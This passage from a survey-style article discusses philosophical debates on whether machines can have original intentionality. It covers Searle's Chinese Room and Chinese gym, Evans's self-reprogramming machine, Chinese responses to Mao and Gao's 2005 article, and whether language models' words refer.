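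The environment may be the more promising part of the proposal. Ziemke (2023), in *Understanding Social Robots*, reports a common view that robots with bodies and senses overcome both the grounding problem and the lack of intentionality that Searle identified. Searle considered a robot much like the machine that Mao and Gao want, with a simulated brain and behavior just like a person's. He agreed that it would be reasonable to attribute intentionality to the robot, but only until people found out that a computer inside it was manipulating symbols.

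### Brain simulation and the Chinese gym

Supporters of the brain-simulator reply say that a computer would understand Chinese if its program copied every nerve firing in the brain of a Chinese speaker answering a question, because it would work as the speaker's brain does. Searle responds with another thought experiment, in which a man opens and closes valves in a system of water pipes arranged like the speaker's neurons. The system gives the right answers, but Searle thinks it obvious that nothing in it understands Chinese.

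This argument is weaker than the original Chinese Room, in which Searle could at least report that he did not understand. Here the man only helps the water to flow, and the conclusion depends on the impression that plumbing cannot understand. The philosopher Gottfried Leibniz had a similar impression about a thinking machine the size of a mill, in which a visitor would see only parts pushing one another. But brains do understand, and a visitor to an equally enlarged brain would see only cells and chemicals.

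The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn raised another objection to Searle. He imagined surgeons replacing a person's neurons, a few at a time, with chips that respond in exactly the same way. The person would go on talking as before, but on Searle's view, Pylyshyn wrote, the words would eventually stop meaning anything to the speaker. It is hard to say when this would happen, or why nobody would notice.

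In 1990 Searle extended his argument to connectionism, in an exchange with the philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland. In his "Chinese gym", a hall of English speakers do the work of a network's units. Together they produce correct answers in Chinese, but none understands the language. The Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had published a similar story in 1961, in which 1,400 students in a stadium pass binary numbers to one another for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a Portuguese sentence into Russian.

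The Churchlands agreed with Searle about the original room, because they thought the brain transforms patterns of activity and does not manipulate symbols by rules. But they objected to the gym argument, pointing out that no single neuron understands English, although a whole brain does. The philosopher Jack Copeland likewise objected that the players' ignorance does not imply that the whole system understands nothing. The physicist Roger Penrose imagined a gym the size of India and found it very implausible that any understanding could exist apart from the people doing the work. His reaction may be right, but people might react the same way to billions of neurons if they did not know what brains can do.

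The gym therefore does not prove that neural networks lack understanding. The original Chinese Room is a harder objection for connectionists to answer. One man with enough time could calculate the activity of every unit in turn, and he would still not understand the answers. If the room shows that no program is enough for understanding, this includes programs that run neural networks. The stronger defence of Mao and Gao's machine is that, besides a program, it would have a physical structure and causal connections with the things its states are about.

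### A machine that reprograms itself

A more recent proposal depends less on copying the brain. In *The Apperception Engine* (2022), Richard Evans restates Immanuel Kant's theory of the mind in computational terms. Evans has also used Kant to set out what a machine would need for original intentionality. Kant thought rational agents are bound by rules they give themselves, and Evans uses this idea as the specification for a machine that reprograms itself.

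Moving a piece of wood counts as moving a bishop only because of the rules of chess. An internal state in Evans's machine similarly counts as a judgement because of rules, but the machine has adopted these rules for itself. This addresses Mao and Gao's complaint that computers are passive. A critic can object that people still wrote the program with which the machine rewrites its rules. But people did not choose the abilities with which they learn and reason either, so an outside origin alone cannot make intentionality derived.

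A machine's self-made rules might still have nothing to do with the world, so Evans separates two kinds of content. Suppose a detective believes the burglar is left-handed, and the burglar is in fact Tom. The detective's belief presents its object as "the burglar", which philosophers call its *de dicto* content. The belief is also about Tom, even if the detective has never heard of him, and this is its *de re* content. Evans uses self-made rules to explain the *de dicto* content.

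For the *de re* side, Evans draws on Robert Brandom's interpretation of G. W. F. Hegel, in which thinkers reinterpret their past judgements as steps towards a better view of the same things. For example, people who once classed whales as fish can now say that they were wrong about whales, rather than that they were talking about some other animal. Evans uses this kind of recollection to explain how a machine could defer to the world, so that whether its judgements are correct depends on the facts.

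Windridge (2017), in *Emergent intentionality in perception-action subsumption hierarchies*, identifies a difficulty for any machine of this type. An autonomous agent in his sense can change both its model of the world and the framework in which it represents the world. It can check whether an animal is a fish by looking at the animal. It is less clear how it could check objectively whether "fish" is a good category, since it observes everything through some framework. People face the same difficulty when they revise their concepts, so it does not by itself rule out original intentionality in machines.

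Evans's proposal and Mao and Gao's both require the machine to respond to the world, but Evans's conditions do not include consciousness. If a machine met those conditions without being conscious, Evans would credit it with original intentionality, whereas Mao and Gao would still call its intentionality metaphorical.

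## Reception and the later Chinese debate

### Reviews and citations

Searches found no review of *Intentionality and Artificial Intelligence*, no prize for it and no citation that discusses its argument. Chinese authors cite Gao's other work. For example, a 2025 article in a Chinese university journal lists his 2004 article on theories of intentionality, his 2010 survey and his 2017 article on artificial agents. All three are close to the book's subject, but the article does not list the book. Such citations show that people read Gao on intentionality, but they are not evidence of the book's influence.

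### Gao's own standard

In the 2024 article, Gao also sets out how Chinese philosophers of mind could get beyond reviewing foreign research. Gao argues that they should diagnose the faults of existing work and that, before generalising about the nature of the mind, they should examine as many individual mental phenomena as they can, especially the typical ones.

The book's text was not available, so this standard can be applied only to the 2005 article, which partly meets it. Mao and Gao identify a fault in AI, but they report the theories of Fodor, Davidson, Dretske and Edelman with little criticism. They also give few examples, such as recognising a written character, drawing a face and hearing a doorbell. None involves pain or a vague mood, which are the hardest cases for Brentano's claim. They go beyond reporting mainly when they combine the theories into a plan for a machine.

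Gao's later work on Asian sources comes closer to the standard. In Gao's 2016 article, the mind has several governing parts, which have separate duties and together make up a whole person. If a mind doesn't need a single governing part that understands everything, then the fact that the man in the Chinese Room doesn't understand Chinese is weaker evidence that nothing there does. Buddhist thought also offers material, since Gao and Hu mention that the philosopher Owen Flanagan had already studied its theories of intentionality. It is not known whether the book uses any Asian sources.

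### Whether the right function is enough

Zheng Xiangfu (2005) takes a different view of Searle in *人工智能的四大哲学问题* ("The four major philosophical problems of AI"), the article that follows Mao and Gao's in the same journal issue. Zheng names intentionality, background knowledge, context and everyday understanding as the problems that AI researchers need philosophers to help solve. Zheng cites nothing by Gao.

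Searle compares a simulated mind to a simulated storm or warehouse fire, which nobody mistakes for the real thing. Zheng replies that brains and machines can have the same function despite their different foundations. If a machine could reproduce human thought, Zheng argues, the remaining difference would no longer matter much, and Searle's insistence on it only makes the mind mysterious again. But a shared function does not settle the matter, because the two sides disagree about whether understanding is like fire, which burns nothing when simulated, or like calculation, which still gives a real answer.

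Zheng also denies that syntax and semantics are ever separate, and asks whether anyone could say that two robots had only syntax if they could communicate with each other. Searle could answer that the robots' designers supply the meaning. This reply is weaker if one robot signals where a box is and the other fetches it, because their exchange then depends on the box as well as on rules for handling symbols. But this example relies on the robots' causal connection with the box, so it does not show that syntax alone is enough for meaning.

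Zheng is less optimistic about machines than these arguments suggest. In the same article, Zheng holds that simulating the human mind and consciousness is impossible in principle, because a physical symbol system works so differently from a mind. Zheng therefore recommends giving each robot a limited task and programming in the conditions that determine what a sentence means. For instance, when a station announcer says that passengers should cross the tracks by the footbridge, the announcer is both stating something and telling people what to do.

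Both articles favour neural networks over symbolic AI, but for different reasons. Zheng follows Dreyfus in treating everyday skill as knowing what to do in particular situations, whereas Mao and Gao hope that a brain-like network will become conscious.

Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun (2023), in *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a homo-intelligence society to a hetero-intelligence society"), argue that AI could be conscious too. They rely on functionalism, the theory that mental states are defined by their causes and effects, whatever they are made of. They compare mental states to mousetraps: anything that turns free mice into caught mice is a mousetrap, whether it is wood or steel. Similarly, pain would be whatever state is caused by bodily damage and causes certain reactions, so a computer with such a state would be in pain. Someone convinced by the Chinese Room argument will not accept functionalism.

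Wang and Ma do not cite Gao. Like Mao and Gao, they use Dretske, but they reach the opposite conclusion. They argue that because devices can carry information in Dretske's sense, things without minds can have some degree of intentionality, and programmers could in principle encode it. This argument is insufficient, because tree rings also carry information but, unlike beliefs, cannot be wrong.

Their robot example, which an anonymous reviewer suggested, is more convincing. They imagine a successor to GPT-4 installed in a robot that connects spoken instructions with what it observes and with its plans for action. They think such a robot should count as understanding what the words mean. It could also make mistakes, and if it picked up a bowl when someone asked for a cup, it might notice the difference and try again. Searle would still say that the computer inside handles only symbols, as he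 did in answering the robot reply.

Wang and Ma, however, deny that human-level AI is possible. They argue that nobody could draw a line between human intelligence and a machine that matched it. They think superintelligence is possible because it would be easy to recognise, just as people can recognise a bald man without knowing exactly how few hairs make someone bald. But men with thinning hair exist even when nobody can say whether they are bald, and a human-level machine could likewise exist even if nobody could tell its intelligence from a person's.

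Wang and Ma also argue that a self-aware machine could gain moral status by declaring that it has such status. They base this on Searle's theory of social facts, in which a piece of paper is money because people collectively treat it as money. The theory requires collective intentionality, so the argument assumes, and therefore cannot prove, that machines can have intentionality.

### What a machine might still lack

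Tian Haiping (2025), in *人与类人之间的道德前景* ("The moral prospects between humans and AI agents"), uses the term "machine intentionality" but considers such intentionality limited. Tian argues that AI agents cannot become more than the tools they started as because they lack subjecthood. Tian compares their intentionality with that of a bat, a familiar example in philosophy since Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that nobody can know from the outside what it is like to be one. One possible reading of the comparison is that a bat hunts insects for its own sake, whereas a delivery robot carries parcels for its owner.

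Tian's main concern is ethical. People can reflect on themselves and be uneasy about what they find, and Tian regards this unease as a limit machine intentionality cannot pass. A care robot, for example, might keep track of a patient's pills without worrying whether it should hand them over. Mao and Gao would say that a robot without consciousness has no real intentionality. Tian's limit is narrower, since a machine could have beliefs about pills without being able to reflect on those beliefs.

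Wei Yidong (2025), in *人工智能发展如何抉择* ("How to choose the development of AI"), proposes a "quasi-mind" (拟心) stage between machines without minds and machines with them. A machine at this stage would behave as if it had a mind but have no real life or consciousness. Wei doubts that engineers can go further, because machines lack the genes and culture that shaped human intelligence. If engineers tried to create machine consciousness without imitating the brain, Wei expects they could at best create a "zombie with a chip" (有芯僵尸), a pun on the Chinese words for "chip" and "mind", which sound the same.

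Wei says that all present AI is strictly mindless but, inconsistently, also places generative AI in the middle stage. Wei defines that stage by how a machine behaves. A quasi-mind might behave more like a person than a thermistor does, but Mao and Gao would call its intentionality metaphorical too, because it is not conscious. So the stage is not halfway to original intentionality as they understand it.

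Wei also recommends neuromorphic systems, which imitate the brain's nerve cells more closely than ordinary neural networks do. Their artificial neurons send brief pulses only when stimulated, and the timing of the pulses carries information. Chips such as Loihi and Tianji build these neurons into their circuits, so they are closer than a program on an ordinary computer to the physical network that Mao and Gao need. But Loihi is still digital, so it would not satisfy someone who thinks that zeros and ones can never produce meaning.

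Wei does not share Mao and Gao's aim of reproducing consciousness, and thinks quasi-minds are enough for society's needs. Wei also thinks conscious machines could cause people far more trouble and might need strict limits.

### What language models change

Mao and Gao listed four things that machines could not do in 2005: understand everyday speech, grasp the meaning of pictures and symbols, recognise faces, and decide what to do in ordinary surroundings. Machines no longer lag behind people with speech or faces. Wei writes that language models can answer questions better than individual people because they draw on more human writing than anyone could read. Wei adds that AI far exceeds people at recognising patterns. Face recognition is one such task, and many people now use it to unlock their phones.

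Wei nevertheless denies that ChatGPT understands the symbols it handles, and describes a language model as searching existing text for the statistically dominant answer. This description is poor, because a trained network calculates each next piece of text and can answer new questions whose answers appear in no existing text.

Neither a better description nor better answers would refute Searle, whose argument about syntax already assumes that the machine answers perfectly.

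Mao and Gao also wrote that it was no surprise that computers struggled with everyday speech, since computers only rearrange zeros and ones by formal rules. Language models do count against this explanation, because they also run on zeros and ones yet hold conversations easily. Either these models have acquired some grasp of meaning, or a machine can converse well without any. Searle can accept the second possibility, but then the failures of 2005 were not evidence that computers lacked intentionality.

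Zheng's advice on context has also become dated. Language models learned from examples how to use context, so programmers did not have to write down the conditions under which a sentence has each of its meanings.

The remaining item on the 2005 list, deciding what to do in ordinary surroundings, is close to what the French philosopher Daniel Andler thinks AI lacks. Huang Houming (2026), in *AI 與人類智慧* ("AI and human intelligence"), reviews Andler's book on whether AI will replace human intelligence. Andler objects to defining intelligence as the ability to solve problems. In his view, people also find themselves in situations, which they understand, use and change by acting. He considers AI "semantically blind" and says it lacks situations in this sense.

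A language model can give sensible advice about what to do when a guest at a party starts to cry. Andler's claim therefore has to be that giving advice is different from being at the party, where what one does affects the guest and one's own friendships. That claim would be harder to apply to a robot that acted and remembered the consequences.

### Whether a language model's words refer

In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024), Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that when a language model prints "Churchill", the word may refer to Churchill even if the model does not understand it. They first consider a reason for doubt: a model trained only on text does not deal with the world as people do. They respond by drawing on externalism, the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head. The text a model trains on has a history that connects it with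 the things its writers were discussing, and they argue that this may be enough for the model's words to refer.

People often rely on such histories themselves. A student who has heard the name "Kepler" once, and believes only that he was some kind of scientist, can still ask when Kepler lived. The question is about Kepler because the name reached the student through a chain of people that leads back to him. A language model's use of "Churchill" has a similar history, but the ant's trail on the beach does not, since the ant would have left the same trail if Churchill had never lived.

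A critic can object that the student intends to use the name for the same person as everyone else does. If reference requires such an intention, a model's words refer only if the model already has intentional states, which is the point in dispute. The account of words in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the same difficulty because it also starts from a speaker's purpose.

Even if reference needs no such intention, the model's words might have only derived intentionality. A recording of a lecture on Churchill contains words that refer to him, but nobody thinks the recording has thoughts about him. A language model, unlike a recording, can produce new sentences about Churchill and correct some of its mistakes when a user points them out. Mandelkern and Linzen's argument from the history of words does not depend on these abilities, so a case for original intentionality would have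 to explain what the abilities add.
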